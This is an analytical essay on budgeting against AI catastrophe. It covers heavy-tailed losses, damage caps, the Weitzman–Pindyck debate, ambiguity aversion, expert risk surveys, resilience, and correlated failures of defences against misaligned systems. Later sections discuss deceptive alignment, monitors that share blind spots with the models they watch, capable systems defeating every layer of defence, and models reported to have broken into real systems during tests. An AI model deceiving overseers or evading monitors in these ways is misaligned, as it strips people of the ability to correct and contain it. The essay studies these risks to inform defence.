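A loss has a *heavy tail* when rare, very large losses make up much of the expected loss. Damage from malicious software that copies itself probably fits this description. Most outbreaks die out before doing much damage, but a few cost billions of dollars, even though the victims can usually restore their systems. A loss can also be large or irrecoverable without having a heavy tail. Suppose a fault forces every hospital in a country to replace its AI systems, at a cost certain to fall between $90 billion and $110 billion. That loss is large, but money can repair it and the range is narrow. The fatal dose ordered by an AI agent in the previous section is irrecoverable, but it kills only one patient.

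These properties affect a budget differently. A larger loss justifies spending more, and irrecoverable losses favour prevention, but a heavy tail can favour damage limitation. People often conflate the properties because the worst AI catastrophes could have all of them.

### A Pareto example

Economists often describe heavy tails with the *Pareto distribution*, which needs only a minimum loss m and a *tail index* α. The chance that a loss exceeds some amount x is

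(m/x)^α

The smaller the index, the heavier the tail. Suppose the minimum loss is $1 billion and the index is 1.1. Half of all failures then cost less than $1.9 billion, but the average is

1.1/(1.1 − 1) × $1 billion = $11 billion

The worst 1% of failures account for about two-thirds of that average. A sample of 100 such failures would have about an even chance of including no loss above $100 billion, even though losses that large make up 63% of the average.

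Suppose damage limitation capped the cost of every failure at $100 billion. Only about 0.6% of failures would have exceeded that amount, but the cap would reduce the average loss from $11 billion to about $4.7 billion. The table shows the same calculation for other tail indices.

| Tail index | Failures above $100 billion | Average loss | Average loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | $2 billion | $1.99 billion |
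| 1.5 | 0.1% | $3 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 1.1 | 0.6% | $11 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 1 | 1% | Infinite | $5.6 billion |
| 0.9 | 1.6% | Infinite | $6.8 billion |

At an index of 2, the cap barely reduces the expected loss, and halving the number of failures reduces it far more. At 1.1, the cap cuts the expected loss by 57%, slightly more than halving the number of failures would. At an index of 1 or less, the expected loss and Tail Value-at-Risk are both infinite. The average of recorded losses then never settles down, because eventually a loss occurs that is large enough to outweigh all the earlier ones. The cap makes the expected loss finite, which halving the number of failures does not do.

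The cap also makes the index matter less. It would be hard to tell an index of 1.1 from one of 0.9 using a few dozen past failures, yet without the cap the first gives an average of $11 billion and the second an infinite average. With the cap, the averages are $4.7 billion and $6.8 billion.

Other kinds of damage limitation don't have this advantage. A measure that halves every loss halves a finite average but leaves an infinite one infinite, as prevention does. At an index of 1.1, a response team that eliminated every loss below $10 billion would deal with 92% of failures but reduce the expected loss by only about a fifth. When the tail is heavy, the money has to go to measures that reduce the largest losses.

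### What could cap an AI loss

Some caps are easy to build. A bank can stop an AI agent from moving more than $1 million a day, and a cloud provider can limit how many copies of an agent run at once. These limits hold only if the agent can't change them or find another route to the same money or computers. Limits on liability and insurance payouts aren't caps in this sense, because they don't reduce the loss itself.

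Using different models can also cap the loss from a single fault. In the earlier insurance example, 1,000 customers shared one model with a 1% chance of a fault that would cost them $1 billion in total. If they were spread evenly over ten models with unrelated faults, each with the same 1% chance, no single fault could cost more than $100 million. The expected loss would still be $10 million, because ten models could fail instead of one, so the change would benefit people who are averse to risk or would struggle to absorb a very large loss.

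Harm that spreads is harder to cap, but people can make it less likely to keep growing. Suppose a loss starts at $1 billion and doubles again and again until somebody stops it, with the same chance s of stopping it before each doubling. The average loss, in billions of dollars, is then

s/(2s − 1), if s is above one half

If the chance of stopping the loss before each doubling is 60%, the average loss is $3 billion. At 55% it is $5.5 billion, and at 50% or below it is infinite, because each further doubling makes the loss twice as large but at most halves its probability. The distribution of losses has a tail much like a Pareto distribution's. A modest improvement in response can therefore greatly reduce the average loss, though it sets no maximum, provided that it works as well on the tenth doubling as on the first. A computer worm may become easier to stop as more people notice it, but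 an AI system that gains money and computing power as it spreads may become harder to stop.

Politics might also limit the worst loss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed both experts and forecasters with good track records. Participants disagreed about whether an AI catastrophe could kill a tenth of the world's population, and some expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules first. That could well happen if AI systems fail gradually and in public, but it offers little protection if the first disaster is also the largest.

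### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists had a similar argument over climate change. The late Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, showed that under certain assumptions a heavy tail overwhelms every other consideration in a cost-benefit analysis. He called the result the *dismal theorem*. As Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, sets it up, it needs three assumptions:

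- people have constant relative risk aversion, so an extra dollar becomes worth more without limit as consumption approaches zero
- they have to infer how variable the future is from limited evidence
- nothing they know puts a firm limit on how bad the damage could be

According to the theorem, there is then no upper limit to how much people should give up today to provide one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future.

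When evidence is limited, uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary makes extreme ones more likely. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a known average. If the standard deviation is also known, the chance of an outcome at least five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the standard deviation has to be estimated from ten observations, the chance of an outcome at least five estimated standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3,700. More observations make the tail of the distribution thinner, but it remains heavy with any finite number. With AI, the old observations also come from systems that developers have since replaced.

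When people are risk averse, very unlikely losses can make the average value of an extra dollar after a catastrophe infinite. Suppose the chance that a catastrophe leaves people with less than a share c of today's consumption is c². There is then a 1% chance that they end up with less than a tenth of it, and a 0.01% chance that they end up with less than a hundredth. With a relative risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much as today to someone with a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to someone with a hundredth. Each further tenfold drop in consumption is 100 times less likely but makes a dollar 100 times more valuable, so it adds the same amount to the average. Because consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero, these additions have no end.

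### The replies of Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, accepted that the choice of distribution matters a good deal. But he concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the theorem's conditions are limited and fail in a wide range of uncertain situations. For the theorem to hold, the tail has to be heavy and people have to be sufficiently averse to risk, as Nordhaus (2010) also stressed. In the example, lowering relative risk aversion from 2 to 1 makes the average value of an extra future dollar exactly $2.

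In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck objects to the first assumption, that the value of an extra dollar can rise without limit. Taken literally, the assumption implies that society should be willing to sacrifice nearly all its income to cut emissions. Pindyck thinks the assumption makes little sense, and shows that any upper bound on the value of an extra dollar removes the infinity, however heavy the tail.

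In the example, suppose an extra dollar stops gaining value once consumption has fallen to 1% of today's level. With a relative risk aversion of 2, a guaranteed future dollar is worth about $10 today. If the bound is at 0.1%, it is worth about $15. With a relative risk aversion of 3, it is worth about $300 with the 1% bound and $3,000 with the 0.1% bound. Pindyck's bound always gives a finite answer, but for very risk-averse people that answer depends almost entirely on where the bound is, and there is little evidence about that.

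Pindyck points out that once there is a bound, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. For example, at a relative risk aversion of 2, a 20% chance of losing 90% of consumption, with nothing worse possible, makes a future dollar worth about $21. That is more than a future dollar is worth under the heavy tail with either bound.

Weitzman (2011) replied that he cared more about the basic ideas than about the theorem. The basic ideas are also more useful for dividing a budget, because the theorem can't rank plans if they all leave an infinite expected loss. The theorem also concerns the value of a dollar that is certain to be there after the catastrophe, and providing such a dollar is closer to damage limitation than to prevention. A reserve that guaranteed everyone 1% of today's consumption, or about $560 a year for an American, would have the same effect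 in the example as Pindyck's bound at 1%. Halving the chance of catastrophe would still leave the expected loss infinite. The reserve would help only if it survived the catastrophe along with someone able to use it.

The Pareto example needs a maximum loss, because no AI failure can destroy more than exists. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each gives a maximum of $80,000 trillion, leaving out future generations. With that maximum, the average loss at a tail index of 0.9 is about $53 billion instead of infinite. Halving the frequency of failures is then useful again, since it saves an average of $26 billion per failure that would otherwise have happened. But the $100 billion cap still reduces the average loss to $6.8 billion, which lowers expected losses nearly as much as halving the frequency three times. At an index of 1.1, the same maximum lowers the average loss from $11 billion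 to $9.4 billion, and the cap reduces expected losses about as much as halving the frequency once.

The advantage of a cap is therefore finite, so a funder who can halve the probability of failure three times for less than the price of the cap should spend the money on prevention. The cap's value also depends on its reliability. If it failed one time in ten when needed, the average loss at an index of 0.9 would be $11.4 billion instead of $6.8 billion.

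### Several catastrophes at once

Society also faces possible catastrophes that don't come from AI, such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that deciding whether to avert each catastrophe by comparing its own benefit and cost can lead to badly wrong decisions. It may be best not to avert some catastrophes, even when the benefit of averting each one, considered separately, exceeds the cost.

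In their model, a catastrophe permanently destroys part of society's consumption, and averting it costs a permanent share of consumption, τ. People would give up a share w to avert it if it were the only one they could avert. With a relative risk aversion of 2, averting a group of catastrophes is as good as multiplying consumption by

[1 + the sum of w/(1 − w)] / [the product of 1/(1 − τ)]

where both the sum and the product cover the catastrophes averted. Suppose there are five similar catastrophes, and averting any one alone is worth 20% of consumption and costs 15%. Each passes the test, but the formula gives these results:

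| Catastrophes averted | Equivalent change in consumption |
|---|---|
| 1 | +6.3% |
| 2 | +8.4% |
| 3 | +7.5% |
| 4 | +4.4% |
| 5 | −0.2% |

The best policy is to avert two of the five dangers. Averting all five is slightly worse than averting none, because the benefits add up while the costs multiply. Each project leaves people with less to spend, so they feel the cost of the next one more. As the future becomes safer and richer, averting another danger does less good.

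This matters only for projects that take a noticeable share of everyone's income. If averting each catastrophe cost 0.15% of consumption and was worth 0.2%, averting all five would be best. Most proposals for AI safety spending are that size or smaller, so judging them one at a time does little harm. But it would be a mistake to judge a programme on the scale of Jones's baseline, which takes 15.8% of GDP for AI alone, in isolation. A government considering that much would need to know what it planned to spend on pandemics and nuclear weapons before it could tell whether the AI programme was worth the cost.

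### Ambiguity about the probability

The probability of a loss may be unknown even when its size is known, which economists call *ambiguity*. Many people prefer a known one-half chance of winning a prize to a chance that is equally likely to be one quarter or three quarters, although the average chance is the same. Someone with this preference is *ambiguity-averse*, which is different from disliking risk.

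The usual model calculates expected utility under each possible probability of failure. An ambiguity-neutral person averages the results. An ambiguity-averse person applies a concave function before averaging, which gives the worse results more weight, and so acts as if the probability of failure were higher than its average.

This pessimism raises spending on damage limitation. The results on prevention mentioned earlier conflict because they rest on different assumptions about how prevention works. *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection* (Snow, 2011) assumes that prevention reduces every possible probability of loss by the same proportion, and finds that ambiguity aversion raises spending on it. *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) mainly considers prevention that lowers each probability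 by the same number of percentage points, and finds conditions under which ambiguity aversion reduces spending on it.

The developer with $100 million and logarithmic utility illustrates the difference. It could lose $90 million, and it thinks the probability of that loss is equally likely to be 6% or 14%. One preventive measure lowers the probability by five percentage points, to 1% or 9%. Another halves it, to 3% or 7%. Both lower the average probability from 10% to 5%. The table gives the most the developer would pay for each of these measures, and for a third that cuts the loss to $50 million. The right-hand column is for an extremely ambiguity-averse developer, which judges every option by its worst possible probability.

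| Measure | Ambiguity-neutral | Extremely ambiguity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Take five points off the probability | $6.5 million | $5.2 million |
| Halve the probability | $6.5 million | $7.3 million |
| Cut the loss to $50 million | $13.4 million | $17.5 million |

Lowering the probability by five percentage points is equally beneficial whether it started at 6% or 14%. But a pessimist expects to be poor more often, so paying for the reduction lowers their expected utility more. Halving a 14% probability removes seven points, compared with three for a 6% probability, and this larger reduction is enough to outweigh the greater loss of utility from paying.

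Much of the conflict disappears if the developer pays for prevention well before the danger arrives. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (Berger, 2014) finds that ambiguity aversion then usually increases both prevention and damage limitation, because pessimism about the future doesn't make money more valuable today. The result requires that ambiguity aversion doesn't increase as a person's prospects improve, and that prevention doesn't make the probability of a loss more ambiguous.

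Prevention that increases ambiguity seems quite plausible for AI, though Berger considers it fairly implausible. Suppose a developer knows that a model has a 10% chance of a serious failure and adopts a new training method that might remove the fault or might only hide it from tests. If the two are equally likely, the average probability of failure falls to 5%, but the developer no longer knows whether the true probability is zero or 10%. Alary and colleagues find that ambiguity aversion discourages this kind of prevention even more than prevention that leaves the ambiguity unchanged. Research that shows whether a method has worked would then be valuable because it makes cautious people more willing to use the method.

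An experiment in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* (2015) gives some support to the more pessimistic result. When no insurance was available, people invested more in precautions if they knew the probability of a loss than if it was ambiguous.

### How far experts disagree about AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its latest survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and asked how likely AI was to cause one if progress up to 2030 was slow, and if it was rapid. In the slow version, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

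| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Medians don't show how much individuals disagree. In an earlier exercise by the same institute, 22 people who disagreed about the danger examined each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

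Believing a single expert wouldn't remove the ambiguity. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that disagreement between experts on the institute's panel accounts for only about half of the variation in forecasts across all questions. The rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

Estimates also vary widely between surveys. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy. For dangerous capabilities alone, such as skill at deception or cyberattacks, the average estimated chance of a catastrophe was 21.5%. The institute's panel gave at most a one-in-four chance of AI causing even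 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2031. Saeri and colleagues also counted harms that are not measured in money, which may explain part of the gap. They acknowledge that their participants were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

Participants in the institute's survey disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, which the tail index also depends on. Their answers still give a rough idea of how heavy experts think the tail is. The median expert put the chance of AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%, and the chance of it killing a tenth of humanity by then at 1% to 5%. An event 16 million times as deadly is therefore only 12 to 62 times less likely. On a Pareto curve with an index of 1.1, it would be about 84 million times less likely.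 These estimates don't show that AI losses follow a single, extremely heavy-tailed curve, because the smaller and larger events may have different causes. Participants expected the smaller events to come mostly from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and a disaster that kills 800 million people would probably have a different cause. If so, records of small AI failures are of little use for estimating the chance of the largest ones.

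Saeri and colleagues also asked what would happen if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. The answers don't show how much of the drop would come from prevention, because stopping a failure and keeping its cost below $100 billion both lower the chance of a catastrophe as the survey defined it.

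The worked example with floors shows how much these disagreements matter to a budget. Suppose an unprotected failure would cost $10,000 million and the lowest attainable probability is a fifth of the starting one. At the sceptics' starting probability of 0.12%, the best plan is to spend nothing, because the first $1 million of prevention would save less than $0.5 million. At the concerned group's 20%, the best plan is to spend $63 million on prevention and $90 million on damage limitation. A risk-neutral funder who gave both groups equal weight would use a probability of about 10% and spend $53 million on prevention and $65 million on damage limitation.

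A funder who was also extremely ambiguity-averse would plan for 20%. Compared with the equal-weight plan, that adds about $9 million to prevention and $24 million to damage limitation. Damage limitation gets more of the increase because prevention is already close to its floor. But if the sceptics are right, the expected loss was only $12 million to begin with, and nearly all of the $152 million is wasted.

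## The case for resilience, and failures that defeat several defences

The $152 million in the last example was either well spent or almost entirely wasted, depending on whose estimate of the danger was right. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no such estimate deserves much trust, because forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events, as car insurers do, nor a precise model, as poker players do. They instead recommend *resilience*, the ability of a society or organisation to absorb, recover from and adapt to harm, including harm nobody foresaw.

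### What counts as resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience to reduce both the severity of harm and the chance that a shock leads to harm at all. A shock could be the theft of a powerful model, or a sudden improvement in what criminals can do with one. Resilience therefore includes some prevention as well as damage limitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts such measures by function. The right-hand column of the table adds the economists' categories, taking harm to the public as the loss event.

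| Function | Biological attack | Cyberattack | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Require a second proof of identity at login | Prevention |
| Absorb | Trace contacts and quarantine | Isolate infected systems while backup systems run | Damage limitation |
| Recover | Use stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics | Restore data from offline backups | Damage limitation |
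| Adapt | Strengthen international biosecurity rules | Report incidents so that others can learn | Mostly prevention of the next attack |

This scheme follows the order of events, like the scheme of avoidance, defence and remedy in the first section. Nearly all these measures work outside the AI model, so someone who puts resilience first would spend on hospitals, power grids and laboratories before alignment research, but could still spend a good deal on prevention.

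### Four premises

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI models to keep improving quickly and to remain widely available. They treat alignment as one part of a portfolio of defences and call resilience "the most neglected component today". Brian Jackson of RAND, an American research organisation, draws on the study of industrial accidents and terrorism in his work on resilience. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries and companies that cope well with AI accidents could overtake those that develop the technology first.

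Taken together, their case rests on four premises:

1. No amount of prevention stops every failure.
2. Dangerous capabilities will reach people who won't restrict them.
3. Nobody can tell in advance which failures will occur.
4. General defences work against many kinds of failure.

If all four are true, many failures will happen despite money spent on making particular models safe, but spending on ways to cope with failures will usually be useful.

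### Accidents that prevention misses

Jackson takes the premise about prevention from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex technology. Perrow argued that when a system has many interacting parts and little slack, small faults combine in ways nobody predicted, so some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices are. Companies are now putting AI agents into systems that already fit this description, and the agents act faster than staff can follow. Jackson therefore expects "normal AI accidents" to keep happening.

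Testing before release also misses faults. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting a diagnosis that doctors had already made.

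But inevitable accidents can still be rare. Nuclear plants were among Perrow's main examples, and American operators have since made serious incidents more than ten times rarer. In the worked example with floors, prevention could not reduce the probability of failure below 2%, yet the best plan at stakes of $1,000 million still included no damage limitation. Incomplete prevention may also be the only protection available, as it is against extinction. The premise is a reason to consider damage limitation, but doesn't show that it should come first.

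### Capabilities that spread

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, compare AI with nuclear weapons. Governments have had some success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no such bottleneck. They say open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year and add that developers can't recall downloaded copies. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards.

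Training costs are also falling. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the researchers who devised the scheme of avoidance, defence and remedy, argues that small groups or even individuals may eventually be able to train dangerous models, in more countries than any regulator could supervise. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands relies on a single chokepoint and leaves society unprepared when that chokepoint fails.

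But even a few months can matter a great deal. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital and utility software, and defenders who have it fix 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. If criminals get an equally good model six months later, 53% of the systems will still be vulnerable. After a year, 28% will be. If defenders fix 20% a month, only 26% will be vulnerable after six months. The delay doesn't help if they fix none. Restricting access and building resilience therefore make each other more valuable here, unlike prevention and damage limitation in the earlier examples. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, since they say testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

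The premise also fits misuse better than misalignment. A misaligned system may do harm while only its developer has it, as Anthropic's models did when they broke into real systems during tests. In that case, the developer's precautions matter more than how widely the technology has spread a year later.

Some resilience measures make misaligned systems harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor list open model releases among the measures that would help if AI is a normal technology, meaning one that spreads over decades and stays under human control, as electricity did. They admit that such releases could make a superintelligent system harder to contain, and advise governments to go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. But governments cannot reverse an open release, because the copies are permanent. Open release is therefore better judged as an irreversible decision, like those in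 the section on waiting to learn, than as ordinary resilience.

### Unforeseen failures and general defences

The estimates in the previous section differ so much that Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of forecasts is understandable. They follow Marchant and Stevens, who argued that risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly because both require identifying risks before deployment.

Resilience has the same problem, because people have to prepare for particular disasters. A government deciding whether to spend $1 billion on vaccines or on spare parts for the power grid has to judge which disaster is more likely. Bengio and colleagues likewise argue that it is difficult to design targeted measures without knowing which risks are most likely or most serious.

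Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many measures are "no regret" policies, which help whatever AI turns out to be. They include early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. These seem sensible, and several are cheap. But a measure can help in every future and still cost more than it saves in most of them, so policymakers still need to compare its cost with its expected benefit.

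General defences can limit harm from many sources. Laboratories that screen orders for synthetic DNA can catch a dangerous order whether the buyer learned what to ask for from an AI model, a website or a textbook. Suppose there are twenty kinds of AI failure, each with an expected loss of 5 units. A general measure that cuts all of them by 10% reduces the total expected loss by 10 units, while a specialised measure that cuts one kind by 90% reduces it by 4.5.

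The comparison changes if most of the expected loss comes from one kind of failure. Suppose that kind accounts for 62 units and the other nineteen for 2 units each, so the total is still 100. If the general measure works only on the nineteen, cutting their losses by 10%, it saves 3.8 units. A specialised measure that cuts the largest kind by 10% saves 6.2. Heavy-tailed losses can produce this pattern, and the failures in the tail may well be ones that ordinary backups and emergency plans don't reach. The number of failures a defence works against is a poor guide to its value unless those failures cause similar expected losses.

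### How much a small advantage is worth

Jackson leaves extinction out of his argument about competition. He describes four possible futures, ranging from small, local AI accidents to accidents that cost far more than AI's benefits are worth but fall short of global destruction. In each, a country benefits from AI every year and pays for the accidents. He then compares the country that develops advanced AI first with a runner-up that gets it later but has 5% lower accident costs. In his illustration of the two middle futures, the runner-up eventually overtakes the first country.

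How long that takes depends on the figures, which Jackson leaves notional. If AI brings each country benefits of b a year, accidents cost the leader c a year, and the leader starts T years earlier, the runner-up catches up after

T × (b − 0.95c) / 0.05c

years, counted from the leader's start. Suppose benefits are $100 billion a year and the head start is five years. If accidents cost $95 billion a year, the runner-up catches up after about ten years. If they cost $50 billion, it takes 105 years. Five per cent is a useful advantage when accidents consume nearly all the gains, and close to irrelevant for national competition when they consume half. Jackson himself says that resilience matters more as AI risk gets more severe.

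Resilience can be worth buying even if it never changes who leads. If accidents cost $50 billion a year, resilience that cuts this by 5% saves $2.5 billion a year, and is worth buying if it costs less than that. Some of Jackson's suggestions would be cheap. A company can cap the number of orders an agent places in an hour, and a household can keep some money in an account that no agent can reach. Others, such as keeping staff who can run a power grid without AI, would cost money every year and give up some of the efficiency that justified using AI.

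### Evidence that resilience works

Nobody knows what a 5% reduction would cost, because there has been so little testing. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks, for example, are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. For biological attacks and general emergencies they list stockpiles, quarantines and simulations, but the examples come from risks that didn't involve AI, and they found little concrete evidence of how well any of these measures work against AI. They also reproduce a World Economic Forum survey of 409 people in 57 countries on readiness for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but it covers only perceived readiness, which may be quite different from actual readiness.

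Cyber defence has the most relevant history. For years, anyone has been able to download "fuzzers", programs that find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of inputs, and these have long been far better at this than unaided people. Kapoor and Narayanan report that fuzzers became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to the software they are testing. They concede that earlier transitions were painful. When malicious programs first began to spread by themselves, attackers had a large advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. The later surge in ransomware, which surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, also suggests that defenders' advantages don't last by themselves.

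AI has already helped defenders. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent, which looks for unknown software flaws, foiled an attempt to exploit one. One case doesn't show what share of attacks such agents can stop, and similar tools also help attackers find flaws. According to one study cited by Bengio and colleagues, attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity, and AI may increase it.

Road safety is the most encouraging comparison in *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles for much of the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags and crumple zones limited the damage from crashes, while speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving prevented some crashes. But this success took decades and followed very many deaths that showed engineers what went wrong. Cars also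 don't get better at defeating safety measures, as AI systems might.

A measure that works on its own can fail because something it depends on has failed. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. Exercises are a relatively cheap way to find such dependencies. For example, a hospital can practise a shift with its computers off to learn whether its paper forms are usable.

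Funding for resilience is small compared with spending on AI. The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI have a $2 million fund. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on AI resilience, which could raise resilience funding substantially, depending on how much goes to that work. The small budgets so far help explain the shortage of evidence.

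### Two defences against the same system

Resilience is harder to achieve when a capable misaligned system causes the failure. The system has already got past its developers' preventive measures, and the abilities that let it do so may also help it defeat efforts to limit the damage.

Suppose a developer has two defences, prevention and response, and each fails against one misaligned system in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time:

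0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Now suppose the systems differ in ability. One in five is strong and beats each defence 40% of the time, while the rest beat each defence 2.5% of the time. Each defence still fails 10% of the time overall:

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1

But the chance that both fail is

0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 0.0325

or 3.25%, more than three times as high. Strong systems make up only a fifth of the total but 80% of those that get past prevention. The response therefore fails against about a third of the systems it actually meets, although it would fail against only a tenth of all systems.

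Adding defences helps less than it would if they failed independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extremes for ten defences that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten defences fail one time in ten billion. If the defences always fail together, they fail 10% of the time, the same as a single defence. The table also includes the case with strong and weak systems.

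| Number of defences | Independent | One system in five is strong | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.25% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.002% | 10% |

With ten defences, the middle case is about 200,000 times as dangerous as the independent one, but each extra defence still helps. Suppose a failure costs $10 billion if the response fails and nothing if it works. Without a response, the expected loss is $1 billion per misaligned system. An independent response would save $900 million of that, and the correlated one saves $675 million. Correlation more than triples the remaining loss, from $100 million to $325 million, but reduces the response's value by only a quarter.

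Response loses most of its value only if some systems can defeat every defence. Suppose 8% of misaligned systems can do this, and the rest beat each defence about 2.2% of the time, so that each defence again fails 10% of the time. Both defences then fail together about 8% of the time, and response saves only $196 million. Adding more defences of the same kind could not bring that probability below 8%. People who expect superintelligent systems tend to have something like this case in mind, so they can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about ordinary accidents and still think response is nearly useless against the systems that worry them most.

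### Where the correlation comes from

Defences can fail together without anyone trying to defeat them. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a bomb with four safety mechanisms that fell from an aircraft as it broke up. The fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up made two others useless, leaving only one. Multiplying the four mechanisms' separate failure rates would have greatly underestimated the risk of them failing together.

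Developers can create the same problem by using similar AI models for every job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that one model writes, another defends and a third tests. If all three learned from similar data, the tester is likely to miss the same flaws as the writer. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. As AI monitors improve, they could therefore become less independent of the models they monitor.

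Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques with seven ways they could fail, including a sudden jump in AI capabilities and a loss of performance so large that developers won't use the technique. They tentatively conclude that many of the techniques could fail in the same ways, though with notable variation. The analysis is theoretical and covers methods for training and designing models, not monitoring or emergency response, so it is evidence only about whether preventive techniques fail together. Dung and Mai consider monitoring and governance promising additions because they work so differently from these techniques.

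A less reliable defence can be the better choice if it fails for different reasons from the other defences. In the example with strong and weak systems, suppose the developer could replace its response with one that fails 15% of the time whatever the system's ability. The new response would look worse in tests, but the two defences would fail together only 1.5% of the time instead of 3.25%. Such a response can't depend on being more capable than the system. Paper records and stocks of medicine come closer to meeting that condition than a second AI monitor does, though they limit only some kinds of harm.

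Tests on weak systems can also be misleading. A developer that tested both defences only on the weak systems would find that each fails 2.5% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of about 0.06%, roughly one-fiftieth of the true figure. Developers face the same problem whenever they use results from today's models to predict how well their defences will work on stronger ones.

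Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations give a system important work only after it has worked well on less important tasks, so a badly behaved system should fail early. They add that many of the defences against a misaligned system, such as financial controls and safety rules, lie outside it. They treat *deceptive alignment*, where a system behaves well until it has enough power to misbehave, as an engineering problem. They expect better AI to make deception easier to detect as well as to carry out.

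This is a good reply for systems that make mistakes. It is weaker for deceptive systems, because a capable one would also have a record of good behaviour. The stronger part of the reply is the use of controls outside the system, provided that people keep those controls independent of AI. Keeping them independent may be getting harder. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than the ability to guard against the risks is growing.

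### Preparing for an emergency shutdown

Few people have studied how to respond to a loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) attributes this to a widespread assumption that nobody could manage such an incident. That assumption may be right for the most extreme cases, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that partial losses of control are common in every complex system. It argues that people can recover from a partial loss caused by AI, but only if every level has systems that can absorb failures, reset and rebuild.

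Society also has to withstand the measures needed to stop a dangerous AI system, which might include restricting or shutting down networks and data centres that hospitals, banks and water companies need. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* treats preparing for such a shutdown as one kind of resilience, and keeping an incident from growing beyond anyone's ability to manage it as another.

Being prepared would let a government act sooner. Suppose a shutdown costs $200 billion and would certainly stop an incident that would otherwise cost $5,000 billion. The government isn't sure that the incident is real. On average, a shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance that it is real exceeds

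200/5,000 = 4%

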